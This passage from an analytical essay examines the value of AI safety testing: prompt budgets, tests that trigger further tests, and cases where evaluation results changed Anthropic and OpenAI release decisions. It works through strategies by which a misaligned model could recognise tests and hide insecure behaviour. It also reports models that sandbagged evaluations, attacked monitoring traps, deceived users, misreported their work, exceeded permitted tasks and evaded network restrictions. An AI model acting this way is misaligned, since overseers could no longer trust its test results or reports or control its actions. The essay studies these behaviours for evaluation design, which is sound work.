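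Concentrating the budget on fewer models is more practical. Suppose a developer has ten models like the one with even odds and a budget of 5,000 prompts. Testing each model with 500 prompts is worth nothing, while using all 5,000 on one model is worth 0.37 units, even though the other nine go untested.

Increasing returns also mean that a small change in the cost per prompt can change the best number of prompts from zero to thousands. In the example, a developer should run none if each prompt costs more than about 0.00007 units, and between 4,000 and 5,000 if each costs slightly less. A developer who gives up because a few hundred prompts didn't help with the decision may be missing a larger test that is worth running.

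### Getting more out of each trial

A rare failure takes many trials to find, so one way to make testing worthwhile is to learn more from each trial. Kaur's formulas also apply to a campaign in which an expert attacks the model and adapts to its answers. The value of a campaign depends on how often it succeeds against unsafe models compared with acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones (invented figures), each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, and three multiply them by 729. For the developer with even odds, three such campaigns are worth 0.31 units, almost as much as 5,000 ordinary prompts.

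An attack's success rate against unsafe models is misleading by itself, because the evidence from a failed attack also depends on how often the attack breaks acceptable models. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, each failed campaign raises the odds that the model is acceptable only 1.5-fold. This holds for each campaign only if they are independent, with a new expert starting from scratch each time. A hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each answer count as a single campaign.

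Developers can also estimate a rare failure rate without waiting for failures to happen naturally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

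Angell and colleagues avoided drawing 10,000 answers by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it needs access to the model's internals. It reduces the number of answers needed per request, not the variety of requests a developer should try, because harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

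*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures without access to a model's internals. The method finds the prompts with the worst results, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats this in stages. Multiplying the probabilities at each stage gives the probability of the failure, so three stages with a 10% chance each would give 1 in 1,000. The method produced estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but the failures were extremely long or repetitive answers, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution. Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures don't show how often such failures would happen in real use.

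Both methods are consistent with Kaur's limits, which apply to independent trials with a fixed failure rate. But the methods suggest that a developer should consider smarter sampling before deciding a failure is too rare to test for.

### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model fails as often in testing as it does in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if a model can adapt its behaviour to the test, and compares this with the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A model can do this without being conscious or having real desires, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically.

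Their example is a coding assistant that a company tests 1,000 times and then uses 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write code with security holes once it is in use. The company releases it only if it never writes such code in testing. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1% of tests, a clean result would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

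If a misaligned assistant can recognise every test and cares only about what happens after release, it will behave perfectly in testing and badly in use. Aligned and misaligned assistants then both pass every time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1 however many tests the company runs, and the tests are what Savage called utterly irrelevant. A failure would still be informative if it occurred. Good performance can also show that the assistant has a skill, since it can't fake an ability it lacks, but poor performance can't show that it lacks one.

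If the assistant can't distinguish testing from use, it has to behave the same way in both. Suppose it gains 1 from each insecure piece of code in use and nothing from good code or from being held back. Its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and leads to about 10 security holes after release. With more tests, it would misbehave less often and still pass about 37% of the time. A clean result would therefore never be strong evidence that the assistant is aligned, but testing would limit the harm it does. If the assistant gains even a thousandth as much from good code as from insecure code, by the same calculation its best plan is never to misbehave.

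The outcome is worse if the assistant occasionally sees proof that it is in real use, because it can behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it is certain. If 1% of real tasks contain such proof and the tests contain no clues, the assistant's best plan is to pass every test and then write about 100 insecure pieces of code, so running more tests makes no difference. If clues appear mainly in tests, a task without clues is probably real, so the assistant may risk misbehaving on one that turns out to be a test and get caught.

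A small suspicion of this behaviour can remove the value of a clean result. Let *h* be the chance that an unsafe model would recognise the test and fail only as often as an acceptable one. If Λ is the likelihood ratio of a result without this possibility, the ratio with it is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × Λ

This ratio can't be lower than *h*. In the earlier prompt-counting example, the developer with even odds needs a ratio of 0.01, so if *h* is above 1%, no number of prompts can justify a release. *h* matters less for tests that look for failures. For the developer who starts at odds of 1 to 200 and plans to release, raising *h* from 0 to 20% reduces the value of the 520-prompt test only from 0.17 to 0.13.

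How much this matters depends on how likely current models are to behave strategically. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.7 recognised a test and planned to give wrong answers to avoid being blocked from release, but then answered correctly. Recognising a test and acting on it also appear to be separate traits. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of test recognition in open models and found that only 1 of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. *h* should therefore be the chance that a model both recognises the test and uses that knowledge to hide a danger, which is lower than the chance of recognition alone.

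Some people would wait for stronger evidence before worrying about strategic models, but Kovařík and colleagues reply that strategic behaviour might go undetected at first and that solutions could take time to develop. Others expect developers to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues think deceiving such an examination may be harder than deceiving an ordinary test, but they see no guarantee that either approach will keep working on more capable models. They also consider the evidence far from conclusive for the opposite objection, that no test will work on a sufficiently advanced AI and that improving tests creates a false sense of safety.

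They also warn against applying their simple models too literally. The models assume that the assistant has no memory of earlier tasks, that an aligned assistant never makes a mistake, and that the company notices every security hole. But a misaligned assistant might choose subtle errors that look innocent or go unnoticed, which even a perfectly realistic test would miss. A follow-up post, *evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, argues that testing is much less useful alone than combined with other tools, such as commitments, penalties and tracking a system's reputation over repeated interactions.

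## When should one test set off another?

A developer can run a cheap test first, as a screen, and pay for an expensive one only after certain results. The screen's value then depends partly on what the second test could add.

### Working backwards through two tests

To value such a plan, start with the second test. For each result of the screen, calculate what the second test would be worth to a developer who already has that result. If that is more than the second test costs, the developer should run it, and otherwise should act at once. The net value of the whole plan is

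V₁ − *c*₁ + Σ P(*r*) × max[W(*r*) − *c*₂, 0]

Here V₁ is the value of the screen alone, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two tests, and W(*r*) is the value of the second test after the screen gives result *r*.

Suppose the test in the running example costs 0.02 and serves as the screen, and a perfect follow-up costs 0.20. The prior is still 5%. After a flag, the developer would hold the model. But there is a 70% chance that the model is safe, in which case the follow-up would let the developer release it and save 1 unit. The follow-up is therefore worth 0.70 at this point, far more than its cost.

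If the first test clears the model, the developer would release it. A follow-up test could save 9 units by stopping an unsafe model, but only 1.2% of cleared models are unsafe, so the follow-up is worth about 0.10 units. That is half its cost, so the developer should release the model without it.

| Plan | Value before costs | Average cost of testing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0.265 | 0.020 | 0.245 |
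| Follow-up only | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Screen, then follow-up after a flag | 0.360 | 0.047 | 0.313 |
| Screen, then follow-up after either result | 0.450 | 0.220 | 0.230 |

The best plan uses the expensive follow-up test on only 13.5% of models. Because these models have already been flagged, the developer is looking for safe ones to let through. A developer who ran only the follow-up would be looking for unsafe models to stop.

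Two tests can be worth running in sequence even if neither is worth running alone. With a prior of 1%, the screen has no value by itself, and the follow-up by itself would be worth less than half its cost. But once the screen flags a model, the follow-up is worth 0.67. Running the screen on every model and the follow-up only on the flagged ones has a net value of 0.031.

### What the screen misses

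The follow-up can't correct mistakes on models that never reach it. In the running example, the unsafe models that the screen misses cause a loss of 90 units per 1,000 models, however good the follow-up is. The value of all testing after the screen, before costs, is therefore at most the screen's sensitivity times the value of perfect information, or 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36.

If the screen's sensitivity were below about 66%, the developer would do better to drop it and run the follow-up on every model. Longer chains miss more unsafe models. If three tests each flag 80% of unsafe models, their errors are independent, and each later test is run only on models the previous one flagged, the chain stops only 51% of unsafe models.

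A screen should also flag models more readily when another test follows it than when it decides the matter alone. Suppose the developer can adjust the screen to catch 95% of unsafe models, but it then flags 30% of safe ones. Used alone, the adjusted screen has a net value of 0.12, half that of the original. Used before the follow-up, it gives the plan a net value of 0.34, higher than the original plan's. A false alarm now leads to another test, which subtracts 0.20, instead of a needless delay, which subtracts 1.

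Companies can use the same arrangement to monitor how people use a model after release. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), describe a system in which a small, cheap model scans content and a more advanced model analyses anything suspicious. This would avoid the expense of running the advanced model on everything, but the advanced model would never analyse a dangerous conversation that the small one had failed to flag.

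A developer can find out how much a screen misses by running the follow-up test on a random sample of the cases it clears. In the running example, each of these checks loses about 0.10 units on the current decision, but it can still be worthwhile if the developer will use the screen on many later models.

### Deciding after every observation

A plan can have more than two stages. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the general form, called sequential analysis, in which the tester decides after every observation whether to stop or continue. In his best-known procedure, the tester updates a likelihood ratio after each observation. The tester stops and takes one action if the ratio rises above an upper bound, takes the other if it falls below a lower bound, and otherwise makes another observation.

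Wald gave simple approximations for the bounds. Let α be the tolerated chance of holding back an acceptable model, and β the tolerated chance of releasing an unsafe one. The upper bound is about (1 − β)/α and the lower bound is about β/(1 − α).

The earlier test of 5,000 prompts passed 82% of acceptable models and 0.09% of unsafe ones. For the same error rates, Wald's bounds are about 5.6 and 1/900. By his approximations, a developer stopping at these bounds would need on average about 3,400 prompts for an acceptable model and 900 for an unsafe one, instead of 5,000.

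The bounds have to account for checking the results repeatedly. A developer who instead applies an ordinary pass mark after every prompt, and stops as soon as the model meets it, will pass more unsafe models than the pass mark was meant to allow.

In Wald's procedure, the tester continues while the probability of danger is in the range where more testing is worthwhile, and stops once it leaves that range. The procedure assumes that whether the model is dangerous doesn't change during testing. A developer's models keep changing, so the developer also has to decide when an old result no longer applies and a new evaluation is due.

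### Events that set off a fuller evaluation

Anthropic's safety policies show several ways to decide when one test should set off another. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first made a preliminary assessment of a model, then ran a comprehensive one only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed comprehensively. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, replaces most of the fixed triggers with a regular Risk Report and judgements about individual models.

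| Type of event | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | A fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power | No fixed amount |
| Elapsed time | Six months of improvements made after training | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Early-warning result | Ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person 2–8 hours starts tests for the ability to automate AI research | A finding that a model has crossed the automated research threshold requires outside review, if the public Risk Report leaves out important information |
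| New use | Not a trigger for a comprehensive assessment | Large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company brings an unreleased model into the next Risk Report |
| Judgement | The officer responsible for the policy may order a comprehensive assessment | A separate analysis is due for a released model that is significantly more capable, or an internal one that poses significantly greater risks |

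A compute trigger is easy to check and doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test. But it may miss improvements made after training. Anthropic had no good measure of those, so it also used a six-month limit.

The newer triggers can take more evidence into account, but the fuller analysis is due only after the company decides that a model is "significantly" more capable. That decision works as a screen, so its mistakes limit the value of the analysis in the same way, and the company has an interest in the answer. For internal models, the 30 days the policy gives Anthropic start when it determines that the risks are greater, not when it starts using the model.

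Testing more often isn't always better. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. It said the delay had let staff get better performance out of the model, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the newer policy's changelog, Anthropic added that the shorter interval had left less time for comprehensive testing and better methods.

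### Do warning signs appear early enough?

An early-warning test looks for a precursor, an ability expected to appear before the dangerous one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) found this approach in the safety plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then. Evaluators choose precursors, design tasks to detect them, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer stops until it has taken enough precautions.

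Using a precursor test as the trigger can fail if the dangerous ability doesn't require the precursor. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code, but for many abilities nobody knows the order. The trigger can also fail if the dangerous ability follows the precursor too quickly. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities might come from the same underlying improvement and appear together. They argue that developers can't yet rigorously justify either assumption, and that regulators should halt development when a safety case depends on assumptions the developer can't justify.

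However, a precursor test can be valuable even if it doesn't work every time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the dangerous ability follows the precursor by four months, the developer needs two months to prepare safeguards, and it tests every six months. The warning comes in time only if a test happens in the first two months after the precursor appears, and the chance of that is one third. Testing every three months would double the chance to two thirds. But if the rush made each test half as likely to detect the precursor, the chance would fall back to one third. So Anthropic's longer interval could have been reasonable even if early warning was its only aim.

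By the same calculation, if progress is twice as fast and the gap shrinks to two months, the developer has no time left to prepare, whatever the testing schedule. The test would then have value for this purpose only if the developer could prepare faster or test for an earlier precursor.

Anthropic has had trouble estimating the gap between a tested model and a dangerous one. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer and that its methods couldn't predict it confidently, but it considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

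By February 2026, the screen for automated research had become less useful. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for one to reach that level. This fits the rule for two tests, under which a developer should go straight to the follow-up when the screen can no longer give a convincing all-clear.

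A fixed testing schedule gives less protection when models improve faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, six months brings almost as much change as a year used to. Three unreleased models also finished training between July and October 2026. If added capability triggered the tests instead, they would automatically happen more often as progress sped up.

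The early warning may also have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold. Acting on a forecast makes sense when the gap is short, because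 waiting for a model to fail the test might leave too little time, but the trigger is then only as reliable as the forecast.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. That reason doesn't establish that the threshold prompted the pause.

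### How quickly an evaluation goes out of date

The best interval between evaluations depends on how fast the system being evaluated changes. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October, Zhang and Esposito (2026) measured this for Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about one batch every two weeks. They checked nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, freezes and conversation structure.

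The scores depended heavily on who gave them. A reviewer who joined in May rated the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. The average raw score barely moved over the whole period, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. If a low score had triggered a deeper investigation, the new reviewer could have set one off while the agent was improving. Zhang and Esposito could separate a change in the agent from a change of reviewer only because the two reviewers often scored the same batch.

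To find the best interval, let *c* be the cost of a batch and *h* the number of weeks between batches, so evaluation costs *c*/*h* per week. Between batches, the agent changes in ways the firm doesn't know about, and this adds *q* to the variance of the firm's estimate each week. The added variance averages *qh*/2 over the interval. If each unit of variance costs the firm κ per week in bad decisions, the total weekly cost is

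*c*/*h* + κ*qh*/2

which is lowest when

*h** = √(2*c*/(κ*q*))

This version of the formula assumes that each batch measures reliability almost exactly and that losses grow with the square of the error. The firm should evaluate twice as often if *q* quadruples, and half as often if a batch costs four times as much.

Zhang and Esposito don't calculate the best interval for micro1, because they don't know the full cost of a batch or the loss from acting on a wrong estimate. But we can use the formula to find how large that loss would have to be for a given interval to be best. Reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks. If that were the full cost of a batch, a two-week interval would be best for a firm that loses nearly $10,000 a week when its estimate is off by 0.2 standard deviations.

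They estimate how long a batch stays informative. The largest change they observed around an update to the agent was 0.20 standard deviations. Without a new evaluation, uncertainty about the agent's reliability would grow to that size in about five weeks, even if the firm released no updates. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, so five weeks is only a rough estimate.

The estimate also relies heavily on a jump in the agent's score in late May, when the firm's records showed no update to the live system. Without that jump and the recorded updates, the estimated drift falls to zero. Zhang and Esposito suggest that staff may have failed to log a change, the company supplying the underlying model may have made one, or the mix of interviewees may have shifted. A fixed timetable caught the jump, but a rule to evaluate after every recorded update would have missed it. A firm that can't see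 every change to its system therefore needs some evaluations that run without a trigger.

### Findings without repairs

Micro1 received new evaluation results about every two weeks but updated the live agent only three times in five months, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Nine batches arrived between the first two updates. Serious failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to a peak of 6.3% in May, and had fallen to 2.5% by August.

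Zhang and Esposito prove that if an evaluation's findings can't change the repairs, the evaluation has no value even before subtracting its cost, however large or frequent it is. The result applies Savage's idea of irrelevance to a monitoring programme. It holds both for a firm that can't make repairs and for one that has fixed its repair schedule in advance. A firm therefore has to set its evaluation and repair budgets together.

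Being able to make more repairs doesn't always make evaluation more valuable. In one example, an agent has one of two equally likely faults. The fault would cost the firm 10 if left unrepaired, and each repair costs 1. A firm that can't make any repairs gains nothing from learning which fault is real. A firm that can make only one repair gains 5, because it would otherwise have to guess which one to make. A firm that can make both gains only 1, the cost of the unnecessary repair.

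The long waits between updates suggest that micro1 lacked fixes more than it lacked information, although a policy of bundling changes into a few large releases would produce the same pattern. The findings could also have guided work on the next version. Reviewers saw a test version get much worse in May and June, and that problem never reached the live agent. But the records don't show whether the evaluation or the engineers' own testing prompted the fix, and the change log contains no reference to an evaluation finding.

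Zhang and Esposito say they can't identify how much of the improvement the evaluations caused, because the firm evaluated the agent throughout and there is nothing to compare it with. About 63% of code changes came within a week of reviewers signing off results, compared with 67% expected by chance. That isn't strong evidence against an effect, since their simulations showed that this check would usually miss an effect even if every change had followed a finding.

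Zhang and Esposito instead calculate what share of the reduction in complaints the evaluations must have caused to pay for themselves. In September, candidates filed about 428 fewer complaints about interviews than they would have if these complaints had kept pace with other technical problems since May. If each complaint costs the firm $100, the evaluations cover the reviewers' pay if they caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25 per complaint, the share rises to 73%. The calculation favours the evaluations because it uses September, when the reduction was much larger than the June to September average, and because it leaves out the engineers' time. To measure the effect properly, Zhang and Esposito recommend recording which finding led to each change and deliberately varying how much evaluation the firm does over time.

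## Have test results changed decisions about AI models?

Since mid-2025, several big decisions at OpenAI have followed test results, including the cancellation of a release. Whether a result changed a decision depends on what the company would have done without it. Companies seldom publish this default, so three of the four defaults in this table are inferences, mostly from how OpenAI treated earlier models.

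| Decision | Default action | What the tests found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Unclear | Small gains over earlier models | Added the safeguards for High capability |
| Cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Probably release without them | Passes on all three required tests | Added the safeguards for High capability |
| Development and release of GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Probably proceed with the safeguards for High | New attacks on well-defended software | Tightened internal controls, delayed some work and limited access |
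| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release in October, according to press reports | More deception and more unauthorised actions | Cancelled the release |

### Safeguards without proof of danger

ChatGPT agent browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company classed it as High for biological and chemical risk and switched on the matching safeguards. The High rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and described its decision as precautionary.

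The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It beat them at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below 42%, the median for scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten hard questions that require a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried the agent thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but it made mistakes that could set someone with some experience back by months.

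No single result seems to have settled the matter. OpenAI explained that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that small improvements add up. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the agent without the safeguards, the signs of improvement changed the decision. But if the trend had already persuaded it to add them, only a reassuring result could have changed the decision. These tests were unlikely to provide one, because OpenAI treats its scores as lower bounds, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability.

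The second default looks more likely to me than the first, but only somewhat.

In June 2025, a month before the launch, OpenAI outlined how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But a company can prepare safeguards without having decided to use them.

Developers can sensibly adopt safeguards without proof of danger when the possible harm is large compared with the cost of the safeguards. The break-even probability is then low, and a developer who waited for definitive evidence would act far too late. *Risky Business*, a paper from NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

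Anthropic had reasoned in the same way in May 2025, when it activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold. The standard's weakness is that "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. Taken literally, it would cover almost any capable model, since no test reduces the probability of danger to zero. OpenAI evidently doesn't take it literally, because in the same launch it judged ChatGPT agent to be below High for cybersecurity, after finding that the agent performed about as well as o3 and couldn't complete a simulated network attack without being given part of the solution.

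### A rule that requires three passes

Seven months later, OpenAI published a much clearer decision rule in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The card says that all past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI assigned a test to each skill.

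- In professional capture-the-flag contests, the model has to break into vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
- In the Cyber Range, it has to carry out an attack with many steps on an imitation network.
- In CVE-Bench, it has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI uses this to measure consistency.

OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary for High capability but not sufficient, because none of the tests includes an actively defended target. A model that falls short on any one of them therefore counts as below High, while a model that passes all three gets the safeguards because it might be High.

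GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, and OpenAI had not classed them as High for cybersecurity. Without the new results, OpenAI would probably have treated GPT-5.3-Codex the same way, so this is good evidence that a test changed a decision. The safeguards included automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI probably did not build all of these after seeing the scores. In November 2025, it had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon. That forecast may have prompted the company to build the safeguards, in which case the February tests determined when it used them.

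Some of the evidence for the change was weak. GPT-5.2-Codex had failed for lack of consistency, yet it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each. If those 102 attempts were independent, the 3-point difference between the models would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the pass mark lay between the two scores, chance could have decided which model passed.

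A rule like this should produce more false alarms than misses if the tests measure the three skills well. But each extra requirement adds another chance to miss a dangerous model. If three independent tests each miss 10% of High models, a rule that requires all three to be positive would miss 27%.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" High, while the system card said only that OpenAI couldn't rule out High. Altman's statement is more confident, but both lead to the same safeguards, so the difference is irrelevant to this decision in Savage's sense.

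### Testing again for the same threshold

A developer that has added safeguards for one model will probably keep them for the next. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI also carried over the cyber safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

From then on, only a convincing all-clear could change the decision. If safeguards replace holding the model in the running example, with the same costs, a 40% chance of danger is above the testing range, so the usual test is worth nothing. The value of perfect information also falls as models improve and danger becomes more likely, from 0.6 units at a 40% chance of danger to 0.1 at 90%.

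OpenAI ran four biology tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. The model scored about the same as its predecessors on most of them and remained below the median expert on the laboratory protocol test. OpenAI kept the existing safeguards. It is hard to see which plausible result would have led it to remove them, though the results might help it follow progress or improve later tests.

If a test could show that a model didn't need safeguards, that result would still be useful, because safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that GPT-6 Astra's extra checks could slow or stop harmless work, including some that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. Testing and adjusting the safeguards may be an easier way to reduce this disruption than trying to show that the model never needed them.

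A test for a given threshold is therefore useful only while the probability of danger is rising through the testing range. A developer should have a test for the next threshold ready before that period ends. OpenAI had little time between thresholds in cybersecurity, where it first treated a model as High in February 2026 and designated one as Critical in September.

In biology, the next threshold is also Critical. Outside experts tried to get ChatGPT agent to help design new biological threats and rated none of the attempts as Critical. OpenAI had no reason to apply Critical safeguards by default, so an alarming result could have changed its plans, although the actual result did not.

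OpenAI still classed GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as only High for biology. According to the blogger thezvi, the model did slightly worse than before on the tests for High and made a little progress on those for Critical. The blogger doubted that it deserved the Critical label but wasn't confident, and would have worried more if OpenAI hadn't already classed it as Critical for cybersecurity. That reasoning makes sense for precautions that serve both purposes, such as protecting a model from theft, but less sense for those specific to biology, because training a model to refuse requests for cyberattacks doesn't stop it from helping with a pathogen.

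Low scores may also become less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that it underperforms of its own accord. But it does weaken the case for treating a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

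On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

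In further tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

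It released the model two days later and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. The finding therefore changed the terms of the release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but its announcements don't give the original date, so the length of the delay is unclear.

Some of what happened that summer had other causes. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, lists this incident and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments that showed the growing risks. OpenAI later linked a two-week pause in some of its training to the Hugging Face incident, and it would probably have paused that training whatever Astra scored.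 The stricter controls announced on 7 August and the limits on public access are much more directly connected to the Critical finding.

After 7 August, OpenAI was already treating Astra as possibly Critical, so further tests of the same threshold had limited value for internal security. They could still affect the release, because convincing evidence that Astra was below the threshold might have allowed OpenAI to release it with fewer restrictions. Once OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating, the release depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. In a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

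Another evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, got less reassuring results. It found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests used different situations, so both findings could be right. But a developer who relied only on the traps would have overestimated how well the model respects limits.

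### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The default decision is clearest in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had already planned to release the update in October 2026. It cancelled the launch in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

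The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A developer who tested only whether the model finished its work would have seen an improvement and gone ahead with the release.

This is the best example here of a result that changed a decision, because OpenAI had a planned launch date and gave the test findings as its reason for abandoning it. But most of the details come from a Wall Street Journal report that other outlets summarised, and OpenAI seems to have judged several kinds of behaviour together rather than applied a published trigger level. The company was also under pressure for other reasons. On 20 September, a different research model had got around its network restrictions, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. Without that pressure, the same test results might not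 have stopped a launch.

OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model and to investigate why the behaviour had got worse, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The findings could therefore guide a repair as well as stop a release. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that training had restarted on 1 October, after the company blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its own agents had found in their restricted environments.

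Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. GPT-6.1 would have launched in October, so users waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an update. This delay was the main visible drawback of acting on the test results. The benefit is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how GPT-6.1 would have behaved in use.

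It is also unclear how fully OpenAI fixed the problem. OpenAI found that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to passages from the GPT-6.2 system card quoted by thezvi. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. Other tests showed that the model had become easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the model refuses and went ahead with the release.

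### What a commitment adds

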